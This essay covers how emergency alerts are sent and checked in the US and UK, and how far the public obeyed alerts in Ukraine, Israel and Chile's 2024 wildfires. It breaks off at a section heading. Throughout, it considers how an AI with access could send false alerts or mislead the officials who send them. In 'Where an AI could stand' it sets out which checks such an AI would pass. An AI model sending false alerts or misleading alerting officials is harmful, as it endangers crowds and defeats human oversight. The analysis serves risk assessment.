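# Emergency alerts as a way to steer crowds: how far people obey, and what would limit an AI with access

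## How an emergency alert reaches people and who can send one

An emergency alert is a short official message that warns people in a given area of a danger and tells them what to do. It may come as a siren, an interruption to a radio or television programme, or a loud tone and a few lines of text on a phone. Governments teach the public to act on these messages quickly, because a flood warning is little use to someone who waits an hour to move. That training raises the question of what an AI system could make people do, and for how long, if it could send alerts or sway the officials who send them. The answer depends partly on the steps an alert goes through before it reaches the public.

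### From the official to the phone

Suppose a river in an American county is about to flood. The county's emergency office is an alerting authority, a public body with permission to send alerts for its area. *Alerting Authorities*, a guide from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), counts more than 1,600 of them across federal, state, local, tribal and territorial government. Whether to send a warning is "a matter of local judgment". Once the county decides to send one, a person the guide calls the "alert originator" writes the message and picks the area and the channels, using an alerting platform, which is software the county buys from a private supplier.

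The platform passes the message to a federal gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). IPAWS checks who sent the message and whether it follows the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), the standard data format for internet-delivered alerts, then sends it over every channel the county chose. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), traces the gateway to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no broadcast alerts before the storm came ashore. The next year, an executive order told the Department of Homeland Security to combine several separate systems into one. IPAWS was created to let a President warn the whole country, but no President has yet used it for that.

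The Emergency Alert System (EAS), one of the two channels that matter most here, carries alerts over radio and television. According to *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), from the FCC, the federal regulator of broadcasters and phone carriers, stations receive alerts from IPAWS over the internet and also by monitoring other stations. They repeat the coded tones they hear, so an alert passes along a "daisy chain" until every station serving the area has aired it. Stations must carry presidential messages, and most also choose to carry state and local alerts.

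Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) go to mobile phones. Carriers receive the message from IPAWS and generally send it by cell broadcast, which reaches every compatible phone in range of a mast without needing a phone number. A WEA message can be up to 360 characters long. Carriers must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, though the FCC makes exceptions for older networks and phones, and for phones with location services switched off. Alerts also go out through weather radio and internet services, and some places have their own sirens.

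Britain relies on phone alerts. *How emergency alerts work*, a government guide, says that masts near an emergency broadcast to every compatible phone or tablet on a 4G or 5G network, with no app or sign-up needed. Only authorised users in government and the emergency services can send an alert, according to *Launch of life saving public emergency alerts* (2023). The country has about 87 million mobile phones, according to the government's *Emergency alert test frequently asked questions* for its September 2025 test, and about 4.5 million people received a real alert during Storm Éowyn that January. Mobile UK, the phone networks' trade body, says in its *Public emergency alerts service launch* that alerts arrive about 4 to 10 seconds after they are sent. A cancellation can travel just as fast, so if a false alert stands for half an hour, most of that time goes on people noticing the error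 and deciding what to do.

### What the checks cover

Authentication means checking that a message or user really comes from the claimed source. Authorisation means checking that this source may send this kind of alert to this area. FEMA handles them as separate steps when a county joins IPAWS. For authentication, the county signs an agreement and receives a digital certificate to install in its alerting platform. The certificate lets it add a digital signature, a code made with a secret key, to its messages so that the gateway can tell the county from an impostor. The county still cannot warn the public at this stage. For authorisation, it must file a second application listing the types of alert it means to send and the territory it covers, and a designated state official or tribal leadership must approve it. FEMA sets the permissions in the gateway only after that approval. A county with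 permission only for its own territory cannot alert the residents of the next one, even with a genuine certificate.

A third safeguard is human approval inside the alert centre. For example, software may draft a flood warning when a river gauge passes a set level, but the warning goes out only after the duty officer has read and approved it. Engineers call this design a human in the loop. Some centres require two-person approval, in which a second authorised person must also confirm the alert. The gateway can establish which county sent an alert, but FEMA leaves the approval arrangements to each authority's own plans and procedures. The FEMA course that covers "defining the approval process" is optional.

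Checking a sender's identity does not establish that the danger is real. A false alert warns of a danger that does not exist. It can result from a mistake, a fault or an intruder, and in the first two cases the sender is exactly who it claims to be. A genuine sender can be wrong, as happened harmlessly in the first British national test in April 2023, when the Welsh version of the message contained a garbled word. UKAuthority's *National emergency alerts system now operational* reported that the minister responsible blamed an online system's autocorrect. The message would still have passed every check on the sender's identity.

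### How people learn to respond

Much of the training to respond to alarms starts at school, where fire drills work because they teach children to leave the building without asking whether there is a fire. Public guidance on phone alerts calls for a similar response. Weston-on-the-Green Parish Council's *Frequently asked questions about emergency alerts* (2023), a British information sheet, tells recipients to stop what they are doing, when it is safe, and follow the instructions. The Department for Education's *What you need to know about the Emergency Alerts test* (2025) warned readers before the test that their phones would probably make a loud noise even on silent.

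National tests teach people only to recognise the signal and connect it with the government. They give no practice in leaving home or taking shelter. On 17 November 2026, FEMA and the FCC interrupted radio and television across the United States at about 2:20 p.m. Eastern time. The script, which Skinner (2026) published that morning in *FEMA conducts nationwide emergency alert test*, included the line "no action is required by the public". The test used only EAS, so no alert went to phones. Tests also leave gaps in what people know. Bean and Grevstad (2023), in *Wireless emergency alerts*, surveyed 1,056 people in the days after the 2021 national phone test and found that a substantial number did not understand well what the system was for, especially its "National Alert" category.

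The November test also showed that people interpret an alert in light of other events. The message contained no instructions, but some people still found one in it. Federal rules require a nationwide test at least every three years, and the agencies had announced this one in September. By the time it took place, a large Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights had filled the news. Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026), a report by Amanda Watford of States Newsroom, describes posts that treated these events together as a sign of coming catastrophe and urged Americans to store food, water and medicine and prepare to live off the grid for at least 90 days. FEMA replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here". Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, cautioned against taking viral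 posts as evidence of a wider shift in belief, and no one has counted how many people acted on the posts.

### Between hearing and acting

People seldom obey a warning as soon as they hear it. They first look out of the window, turn on the television, ring a relative or watch what the neighbours do. Researchers call this search for information and confirmation milling. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues examined whether the wording of a phone alert could reduce it. *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti*, an overview of the field Mileti helped to found, says that good wording does reduce delay. Practitioners use a checklist of five elements: source, hazard, location, guidance and time. If a message leaves one out, people look for it elsewhere.

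Milling, the pause in which people check a warning before acting on it, can delay them by minutes they may not have in a real tornado. If the alert is false, they might use that pause to discover that something is wrong, and it is often the only protection left once the message has gone out. Researchers have spent decades trying to shorten the pause, and an AI that could send alerts would benefit from every success of that work.

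How well the pause protects people depends on where they look for confirmation. Denbighshire County Council's *Emergency Alerts* advises that the British public can check whether an alert is genuine on a government web page. This exposes a hoax text message, but it is much less use against a false alert sent from inside the system, which would presumably appear on the page too. The American internet feed has the same limit because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it posts every public alert sent through IPAWS. To confirm an alert, people need a source that does not depend on the alert system, such as a weather radar, a police officer in the street, or, for a flood alert, their own view of whether there is any water.

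Some people now ask a chatbot about severe weather. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) replayed 117 real cases to a language model and had people label the answers by hand. Without access to official alerts, the model implied that conditions were calm in 26 of the 69 answers it gave while an alert was in force (37.7%). Instructing it to admit that it could not see alerts did not help, as it did the same in 31 of 69. When the model was given the alerts, it stopped giving false reassurance, but under a plain prompt it raised some alarm on 87.5% of the quiet days used for comparison. The study also found that test messages can enter a simple data pipeline as if they were real alerts. A chatbot without access to alerts may therefore lead people to dismiss a genuine warning, and one that reads the official feed may reinforce a false one.

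### Reach, response rate and time to correction

Three quantities describe an alert's effect on a crowd. Reach is the number of people who receive the alert, and response rate is the share of them who do what it says. Multiplying the two gives the number of people who act. If a hypothetical alert reaches 100,000 people and 30% of them comply, 30,000 people act. The third quantity, time to correction, is the time between a false alert and an authoritative cancellation on the same channel. It roughly measures how long people keep acting on the false alert, though some will stop earlier and others will miss the cancellation.

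RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) describes a large survey run immediately after the national phone test of October 2023. The survey found that 91% of Americans received the test, according to *Do Alerts Really Work?*, a podcast episode from The Alerting Authority. The French journal Risques infos reports that 17% of the survey's 80,171 respondents had switched off alerts of some kind. They could still receive the test because it went out as a National Alert, the only category that nobody can turn off, as The Conversation's *Nationwide test of wireless emergency alert system could test people’s patience* notes. People can turn off a county's flood warnings, so those would probably reach a smaller share of the people in the area.

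Response rates are harder to measure. A phone that receives a cell broadcast sends nothing back, so, as The Alerting Authority points out, even data on receipt has to come from surveys. Lord Harris told a UK Parliament committee that another technology, text messages sent to phones by location, had let officials see how many recipients responded. Britain chose cell broadcast, which is faster over a wide area. Response also varies with circumstances and can fall when alerts are repeated or prolonged, an effect known as alert fatigue.

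Time to correction depends on preparation. The definition requires the correction to go out on the same channel as the alert, because a family that took shelter after a phone alert may never see a denial on television. FEMA's drafting tool for authorities, the Message Design Dashboard, gained a category for all-clear messages only in April 2025. FEMA also makes every authority send a practice message each month in a closed test environment, and cuts off an authority's live access if it misses three in a row. This exercise keeps staff able to send an alert but does not require them to practice withdrawing one.

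### Where an AI could stand

An AI could be a tool inside the alert centre. The Message Design Dashboard already turns an official's details into draft alerts automatically, using vetted text for more than 50 hazards. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, found 1,179 AI-enabled products of possible use to emergency managers, though most state and local offices were still at the earliest stages of adoption. Language tools are the furthest along. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) describes how the National Weather Service came to offer AI translations of its warnings in five languages. *CrisiLangs* (2026) provides data for models that help operators write warnings in several languages, and *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) examines a language product already in use at an American 911 centre. Translation makes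 human review harder, because a duty officer who cannot read Vietnamese cannot check the Vietnamese text. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, weakens review further.

An AI could also advise the official who decides whether to send an alert. In the workshops behind *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), American emergency managers said AI had helped to plan evacuation routes and sharpen hazard forecasts, but most remained cautious about it. An AI in this role doesn't use the alerting platform itself. If its forecast is wrong, or if it misleads on purpose, an authorised official sends the alert with a valid certificate to an area the county may lawfully warn, so authentication and authorisation checks don't catch the problem. The only safeguard is an official who can check independently whether,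 for example, a river is rising.

In the remaining position, the AI is an intruder that sends or tries to send alerts without permission. Authentication prevents this as long as the intruder lacks genuine credentials. If the intruder had a real employee's login, the gateway would accept it as that employee. Authorisation would still limit it to the alert types and territory of that account. Two-person approval would still require a human to approve the alert before it reached the public, provided that the software enforced the rule and a single login could not satisfy it.

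## How quickly people obey: air-raid alerts in Ukraine, 2022

Surveys can establish how many people received an alert, but they are a poor guide to what people did in the next few minutes, since respondents forget or describe what they meant to do. Phone location data from the war in Ukraine gave researchers a more direct measure. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, two Ukrainian companies worked with the government to build Air Alert, a phone app that tells people when an air attack threatens their region and when the danger has passed. Officials sent thousands of alerts over the following months, while millions of phones recorded where their owners went. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) matched the alerts to these movements minute by minute.

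### Matching alerts to movement

Air Alert users pick one region and get a loud alarm for it, even on a silenced phone. People had downloaded the app about 5.3 million times by September 2022. Sirens and channels on the messaging service Telegram carried the same alerts, so the study measures the response to all of these warnings together. Each alert gave only the place, the type of attack and the start or end of the danger. The study used 3,256 air-raid alerts from 15 March to the end of September 2022.

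The movement data came from Veraset, a company that collects the locations phones share with ordinary apps. The researchers discarded unreliable readings, which left about 500 million location records from 17 million phones, roughly 60% of the connected population.

They analysed these records with an event study, a method that lines up many instances of the same event and looks for a change at the moment it happens. Minute zero is the minute of the alert. For each alert, the authors took the ten minutes before it and the thirty minutes after it, and estimated:

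movement of phone *i* in minute *t* = δₜ + εᵢₜ

Here δₜ is the movement that phones in the region share in that minute, and εᵢₜ is the part specific to one phone. The authors ran the calculation separately for each of the 3,256 alerts and pooled the results. If alerts had no effect, δ would be about the same before and after minute zero.

The jump in movement at the minute of an alert is good evidence that the alert caused it, because civilians could not have known exactly when one was coming. The timing depended on when the military detected aircraft and missiles. Movement was also steady in the ten minutes before an alert, so people were not already running for cover. The weather, the time of day and general fear of the war cannot explain the jump, since they barely change from one minute to the next. The method is less able to rule out other events in the same few minutes. An explosion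 or air-defence fire soon after the alert would also make people run, and may account for some of the measured response.

### A fast response that faded

Phones moved farther and faster within minutes of an alert. During longer alerts, movement stayed elevated for hours, although the data included too few four-hour alerts to be sure about movement near the four-hour mark. After a false alert, much of the crowd could therefore have moved before a cancellation arrived.

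The authors then divided the war into March and April, May and June, and July to September. People responded strongly in the first four months and much more weakly from July. The decline was smaller in the countryside than in cities.

A switch to nearby cellars does not explain why Ukrainians moved less after alerts by summer. A family that shelters in a nearby cellar covers less ground than one that runs down the street, so the researchers used altitude data from phones to check whether people had started going down instead of away. In March and April, phones did drop after an alert as their owners went underground, but later in the war the drop shrank to roughly zero.

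Ukrainians also follow a "rule of two walls", which means sheltering indoors with at least two walls between oneself and the outside. Someone who steps from the bedroom into the hallway barely moves, so a shift towards this kind of sheltering could look like a declining response in phone data. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home, and then only phones already on the move. Few of their owners could have been sheltering in a hallway, yet their response declined almost exactly as it did in the full sample. The government had also publicised the rule by mid-March 2022, so people are unlikely to have been gradually learning of it over the summer.

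The response to alerts declined in a similar way in areas where recent alerts had more often been false and in areas where they had less often been false. If the decline came from people learning which alerts to discount after many were followed by no attack, people in areas with more reliable alerts should have kept responding. The researchers calculated how often alerts in each area had proved false over the previous two weeks and split the sample at the median. Windows of three and seven days gave the same result.

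Van Dijcke and colleagues favour alert fatigue because of a further comparison that split the sample by how long an area had spent under alert in the previous three weeks. Early in the war, the two groups responded alike. Later, the response fell in both, and it fell further where people had spent more time under alert. In their discussion, they describe this extra fall as marginal, so the case for fatigue also relies heavily on their ruling out other explanations.

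"Fatigue" can mean that people are too tired to go down to the cellar again or that they have stopped being afraid of missiles, and movement data cannot separate the two. The difference matters for other kinds of alert, because someone who no longer fears missiles may still run from a flood.

### The effect on casualties

The researchers also found that in the early months, casualties were lower when people moved more after an alert. They then estimated how many casualties the alerts had prevented, allowing for changes in the intensity of the fighting and the deadliness of the weapons. If nobody would have moved without an alert, the alerts prevented 1,617 casualties, equal to 45% of those recorded. If people would have taken some cover anyway, at the level seen in the last months of the study, the estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%.

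Both percentages are relative to the casualties that occurred. As a share of the casualties that would have occurred without alerts, they are about 31% and 26%.

A second calculation estimated the effect of fatigue. If people had kept moving as much as they did in the first months, a further 8 to 15% of recorded casualties might have been avoided. The range comes from different ways of averaging people's movement and the severity of the attacks.

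These estimates are less certain than the movement results. Alerts came at close to random minutes, but how much people moved in response was not random. A town where people moved a lot may also have had better shelters, in which case the estimates would overstate how much movement protected people. The estimates also rest on the assumption that movement protected people as well in September as in the spring. If more people were sheltering effectively indoors by then, the harm from fatigue would be lower than 8 to 15%.

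### What revived the response

Despite their fatigue, people responded more strongly to ordinary alerts on days when the Ukrainian government also sent special nationwide warnings about credible intelligence of Russian operations. It sent these warnings around Victory Day, Independence Day and a day of mourning for war victims. The study's overview describes the response on those days as nearly twice as large, but its detailed estimate, which is safer to use, is an increase of about 50% over the median for similar alerts in the same period. The warnings may not explain the whole increase, because people could have been more anxious on those dates anyway.

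Distance from the fighting made a similar difference. Within a single alert region, where the threshold for sounding an alert was the same for everyone, people 275 kilometres farther from the front line responded about half as strongly. The researchers take this as a sign that people act on an alert when the danger feels close. Van Dijcke said in the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* that the fatigue did not seem inevitable. This is encouraging for an authority trying to keep people safe in a long war. It also means officials cannot count on a weary public to ignore a false alert, since people may respond strongly again if they have a new reason to be afraid.

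### What phone movement cannot show

The study's data cannot show what share of people responded, because average movement rises by the same amount whether a tenth of the phones travel a kilometre or all of them travel 100 metres. The data also do not show where people ended up. A driver who speeds home and a family that runs to a metro station both count as movement, although only the family has reached a shelter.

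The data cannot reliably show small movements, such as going from a bed to a hallway, because the researchers kept location readings with a margin of error of up to 150 metres. Their tests on people away from home suggest that undetected indoor sheltering did not cause the decline in 2022, but the tests don't show how many people took cover that way. The data also miss anyone without a smartphone, which probably includes many young children and old people. Many Ukrainians were relocating, so the phones in the September data did not belong to quite the same people as those in March, an issue the researchers address in an appendix. Their code is public but Veraset's location data are not, so others cannot freely repeat the central analysis.

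### Ukraine and Israel since 2022

Ukrainians have since lived under far more alerts. New Lines' *How the Sound of Drones Inflicts Psychological Trauma in Ukraine* cites a count of 19,219 air alarms in 2025. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 3,256 alerts in the phone study, which covered six and a half months and left out some regions. The pressure on Kyiv grew again in late August 2026, when Russia began sending jet-powered drones by day as well as by night. *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv* (Zoh, Kelm and Garasym, 2026) counts 46 alerts in the capital in four days. On 27 August the city spent a record 14 hours under alert. The article points out that four one-hour alerts disrupt a day more than one four-hour alert, because people must stop work, go to the shelter and come back each time. Meduza's *Kyiv has learned to live between air raid alerts* (2026) describes the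 same pattern continuing into October.

Nobody can obey every alert under these conditions. The Kyiv Independent described a siren in Kharkiv that lasted about 50 hours, and quoted the objection that a person who responded to every siren "might just never leave" the shelter. A siren can also sound when a fighter jet takes off in Russia or Belarus, even if it is not heading for Ukraine. Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026) reports that more Ukrainians now sleep through alerts or wait a few more minutes before going to the shelter.

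Many people now obey alerts only partly. According to Save the Children's *Children anxious, fearful after 4000 hours of air raid alarms*, exhausted families increasingly shelter in hallways or bathrooms, which are less safe than a basement or a metro station. Myronyshena (2026), in *Kyiv now feels like a front-line city*, describes residents doing this at night while checking Telegram for updates. Phone data would show most of them as not having moved. Checking Telegram is a form of milling, so it gives some protection against a false alert but delays people in a real attack.

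Israel has an actual response rate, though it is self-reported. Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation "Roaring Lion"* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in late March 2026, during the war with Iran. When a siren sounded, 66% said they always went to a protected space, 16% said they usually did, and 18% said they usually did not. People with no shelter counted as complying if they went to the safest place available, such as a stairwell. Those who sometimes stayed put mostly gave reasons to do with motivation and risk. These included tiredness and a belief that a missile was unlikely to hit them, the two states of mind behind "fatigue".

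An 82% response is high given how many alerts Israelis had already received. Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that issues the alerts, had sent more than 60,000 rocket alerts since October 2023, according to *Ninety Second Nation* (2026). Israelis may have kept responding because the attacks were real and many had a reinforced room at home. About half the population has one, and in the survey, people with protection in their apartment or on their floor followed the guidelines more than others. People seem to keep complying for longer when they only have to walk to another room.

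About two-thirds of respondents also stayed in the shelter until the Home Front Command announced the end of the event. If most people wait for an official all-clear, a prompt correction on the same channel should let most of those who obeyed a false alert leave shelter. *Injuries while seeking shelter during air-raid sirens* (2026), which compares two armed conflicts in Israel, warns that sirens can cause injuries as people hurry to shelter. A false alert would carry the same risk without protecting anyone, and a correction would come too late for people who were already hurt.

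### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

Forecasters have long worried about the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from research on American tornadoes, where a warning is a false alarm if no tornado appears in the stated place and time. About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms in this sense. Forecasters usually had good reason to issue them, so they differ from alerts sent by mistake or by an intruder.

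Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the increase found in such studies at 29 to 40%. Casualty figures show only indirectly how people respond to warnings, so Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a warning about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. However, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, so it is hard to say how the ratio could have influenced them.

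Other researchers found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with county records. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. But nearly all respondents lived with unreliable warnings. The average county false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of respondents every local warning had been a false alarm. With so few reliable counties for comparison, the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

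The Ukrainian results fit the more sceptical view. A weaker response was associated with more time spent under alert, but not with a higher share of false alerts. The tornado studies may disagree partly because tornado warnings are occasional, while the Ukrainian alerts came day after day. Repetition can weaken a response even when the danger is real, as *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) found for later evacuation messages in Chile.

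People also seem willing to forgive an isolated error. On 26 October 2024, after a year of near-daily missile alerts, Israel's earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards (*Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, 2026). Most still wanted earthquake alerts and meant to follow them, though they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. This suggests that weariness with alerts about one danger does not automatically spread to alerts about another, but the survey recorded intentions, which people do not always carry out.

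Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when the warnings gave a probability. Narrowing the area a warning covers may also help. An Israeli military official told The Media Line, for *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, that the military had done this during the 2026 war to keep public trust. She added that some people still left shelters early or kept driving through the sirens, and that a hit nearby made people take alerts seriously again.

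An authority can use these remedies only on alerts it controls. If an AI gained access and sent a false alert, the Ukrainian data suggest that people could move within minutes, before most authorities could correct it. If it kept sending false alerts, each would probably move fewer people than the last. The public would then be tired of alerts when the authority next issued a genuine warning, and in Ukraine that fatigue accounted for an estimated 8 to 15% of recorded casualties.

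## Who leaves when told to evacuate: the Valparaíso wildfires, 2024

How fast Ukrainians ran for cover is a poor guide to how many people would obey an order to evacuate, because evacuating is harder. Most people need only a few minutes and a flight of stairs to reach shelter. To evacuate, they have to leave home, perhaps for days, often without knowing where they will sleep. Some have no car, and others have animals or a sick parent to move.

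The closest measurements of how people respond to an evacuation order come from central Chile. On 2 February 2024 wildfires spread through the Valparaíso region, which has about 1.8 million inhabitants. They killed 137 people and were the country's most severe in three decades. Officials sent evacuation alerts to phones through SAE, the national alert system. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS evacuation*, compared the timing of those alerts with phone network activity.

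### Counting phones at each tower

The data came from Movistar, a carrier with 28% of the Chilean market, and covered about 580,000 devices and 595 towers. For each 15-minute period, the researchers counted the different phones each tower handled and compared the count with the same weekday and time a week earlier. They did not follow individual phones. If phones stopped appearing at a tower, the researchers assumed their owners had gone somewhere else.

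The first alert went out at 16:45 and told people to leave Quebrada Escobares, a sector of the commune of Villa Alemana. Phone activity was already climbing. It peaked at an average of 658 phones per tower, about 50% above normal, and then fell to 132. The study reports this as an 80% drop within an hour and a half, but the drop is closer to 70% when measured from a normal day's level.

Elejalde and colleagues think the rise before the alert came from people who had left their home Wi-Fi and were using the mobile network to look for information and coordinate with one another, which is milling on a large scale. In their view, the alert confirmed a danger that people had already noticed. People who received a false evacuation order would see no smoke, so these figures probably overstate how many would leave.

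### How much of the drop was people leaving

The timing of the alerts makes it hard to treat the 80% as a measure of obedience. The 16:45 alert named an area served by only two towers. The next alert to name new places came at 18:30 and covered 28 more towers, and by the end of the evening the total was about 60. Yet by 18:15, before an alert had told people near most of the towers to leave, 77 to 90% of the towers, depending on the income of the area, had lost at least three-quarters of their normal number of phones.

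Phones also disappeared from places that no alert ever named. To compare towers of different sizes, the researchers used an index:

REX = (phones now − phones normally) / (phones now + phones normally)

The index is 0 on a normal day and −1 when no phones are left. Reading it as a percentage understates the change, because an index of −0.47 means roughly 64% fewer phones. The table gives the lowest values on 2 February with their approximate percentage equivalents.

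| Income of area | Unwarned towers: index | Fewer phones | Warned towers: index | Fewer phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.47 | 64% | −0.87 | 93% |
| Medium | −0.56 | 72% | −0.80 | 89% |
| High | −0.81 | 90% | −0.93 | 96% |

If the columns for unwarned towers reflected only departures, well over half the people in the unwarned parts of the region would have left within about three hours. The roads could hardly have carried that many people, so some phones must have dropped out of the count for other reasons. The researchers list reduced phone use, network congestion and damaged equipment as possibilities.

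Congestion is a more likely explanation than equipment failure for Friday evening's drop in phone counts, though nobody has measured how much of the drop it caused. According to TVyVideo's *86 Telco antennas affected by fires in Chile*, the telecoms regulator counted almost 300 antennas out of service at the worst point. Fire had damaged ten of them, and the rest had lost mains power and run down their backups. Convergencialatina's *National mourning for fire deaths* reports that Movistar had to restore service amid continuing power problems. But the outages peaked on Saturday 3 February, whereas the phone counts collapsed on Friday evening and were back to normal by about one in the morning.

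A companion study, *Evacuation patterns and socioeconomic stratification in the context of wildfires in Chile* (Naushirvanov, Elejalde and colleagues, 2024), used the same carrier's data to see where phones were at night. It covered 47,487 phones whose owners had a stable home and had been near the warned places. About 60% of these phones were away from home for at least one night between 31 January and 4 February. That is not a compliance rate, because the period begins before the fire and many of the owners lived outside the sectors told to leave.

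Among the phones in that 60%, the share away from home on a given night rose by 27 percentage points compared with the same phones before the fire, and by 12 points compared with people elsewhere in the region. The researchers had picked this group because its members had been away, which inflates both numbers. Someone who left at six and returned at midnight would count as a departure in the tower data but not in the overnight data, so both studies could be right. Still, figures for one fire, from one phone company's data, range from 12 to 80%, so anyone quoting a response rate for an evacuation order needs to say what it measures.

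### The second day

The first alert on Saturday, at 10:45, had no visible effect on the phone counts. Later alerts that day had some effect in high-income areas, where the index fell to −0.25 (about 40% fewer phones than normal), but low-income areas showed no noticeable change. Even communities that received their first alert on Saturday reacted far less than people had on Friday.

Elejalde and colleagues see this as possible alert fatigue, noting that their statistical model explained 29 to 43% of the variation in phone counts on Friday but only about 3% on Saturday. That shows Saturday's alerts no longer coincided with large movements, but not that people were tired of alerts. The residents most willing to leave may already have left, and by Saturday the others had seen for themselves where the fire was. In Ukraine the response took months to fade, so one night seems a short time for fatigue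 to set in, even in a region that received 51 alerts by 6 February.

The researchers appear to have grown more careful too. In their earlier draft, *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, they described people acting "in response to" the messages. In the journal version, they often describe what people did after the messages instead, and they added most of the caveats about congestion and damaged equipment.

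### Rich and poor areas

To separate the effect of being named in an alert from the general alarm, the researchers compared warned and unwarned towers with this model:

REX = β₀ + β₁T + β₂I + β₃TI + β₄G + β₅GT + β₆GI + β₇GTI + ε

T is time in quarter-hours. I switches from 0 to 1 once the first alert has had time to take effect, and G is 1 for a warned tower and 0 for an unwarned one. The most important coefficients here are β₂, the sudden drop at unwarned towers, and β₆, the extra drop at warned ones.

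In high-income areas the index fell by 0.675 at unwarned towers and by a further 0.114 at warned ones. In low-income areas the two figures were 0.393 and 0.360. Being in a warned area therefore accounted for about a seventh of the total drop in richer places and almost half of it in poorer ones. (The study had no data on household income and used the share of residents with higher education instead.)

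Elejalde and colleagues conclude that poorer residents depend more on an official instruction, while richer residents leave as a precaution with or without one. Having a car and a second place to stay would explain much of this difference. In the overnight data, people from the poorest areas moved the shortest distances and stayed away the longest. Towers counted as warned if they were within five kilometres of a place named in an alert, so the people near them were also closer to the flames. Some of the extra drop at those towers is probably a reaction to the fire rather than the alert.

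The model fitted the data best with an assumed delay of an hour and a quarter between the alert and the drop, which gives a rough idea of how quickly people responded. Ukrainians, by comparison, moved within minutes of a siren. The longer delay is plausible, even if the size of the drop is not, because packing a car and collecting children from a relative takes longer than walking to a cellar.

### Shadow evacuation

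Shadow evacuation happens when people outside the area told to leave also leave. It can save lives if a fire changes direction unexpectedly, but it also adds traffic to the roads that people in danger are using. A family leaving the threatened valley may queue behind families from a town the fire never reached.

The Chilean alerts were imprecise. The text of the first one named a single sector, but the official record gives the alert area as the whole commune of Villa Alemana. People well outside Quebrada Escobares may have received the message, and others would have heard of it from relatives or the news. Shadow evacuation happened in Valparaíso, but its size is uncertain because of the doubts about the network data.

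The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of how many people leave, because researchers asked people directly whether they had left. The reactor failed on 28 March 1979. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, a group of a few thousand people. A telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that about 144,000 people left, roughly two in five of those living within 15 miles. Another research team, which held 3,649 telephone interviews over 18 months, also found that far more people left than the governor had advised to leave.

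No one around Three Mile Island could see or smell radiation, so people left because of what they had heard. The instructions were confusing, because on the same day as the evacuation advice, the governor had also told everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Since people were relying on what they were told, the accident resembles a false alert more closely than a wildfire does. But a reactor really had failed, and the news had covered little else for two days. Far fewer people might have left if they had received only an unsupported message.

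Shadow evacuation also weakens authorisation as a safeguard. An AI authorised to alert only one county could still prompt people in the next county to leave, because those near the border may hear about the alert from neighbours or television, or see others driving away.

### The people who stay

Many people do not leave even when the danger is plain. *Evacuation Decisions* (Zaika, 2023) reports a July 2022 survey of about 2,000 people in cities across the ten Ukrainian regions most affected by the war. In the first five months of the invasion, 38% had left their homes, while the majority had stayed through shelling and, in some places, occupation.

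A 2017 systematic review by Thompson, Garfin and Silver, cited by Elejalde and colleagues, found that compliance with evacuation orders in natural disasters depends on how much danger people perceive, how far they trust the authorities and what their circumstances allow. In the American studies that Naushirvanov and colleagues summarise, people with higher incomes were more likely to leave and to reach safer places, inside and outside mandatory evacuation zones. Unemployed people left later and travelled shorter distances. Disadvantaged minorities were less likely to evacuate than wealthier white residents.

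The Ukrainian survey found a similar pattern. Car owners, women, married people, families with children, and people with more money or education were more likely to leave. Older people and those with larger families tended to stay. Perceived danger mattered less than disaster research would predict. People who left rated the risk of death or injury higher, but people who stayed worried more about their homes being destroyed, and both groups rated the risk of violence or robbery about the same.

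Having a plan was more strongly associated with leaving. Before the invasion, only 15% of respondents had even a rough idea of where they would go. Among people with a plan, 59% left their city, compared with 36% of those without one. Zaika notes that people already inclined to leave may have been the ones who made plans, so planning may not explain the whole gap.

### What better wording adds

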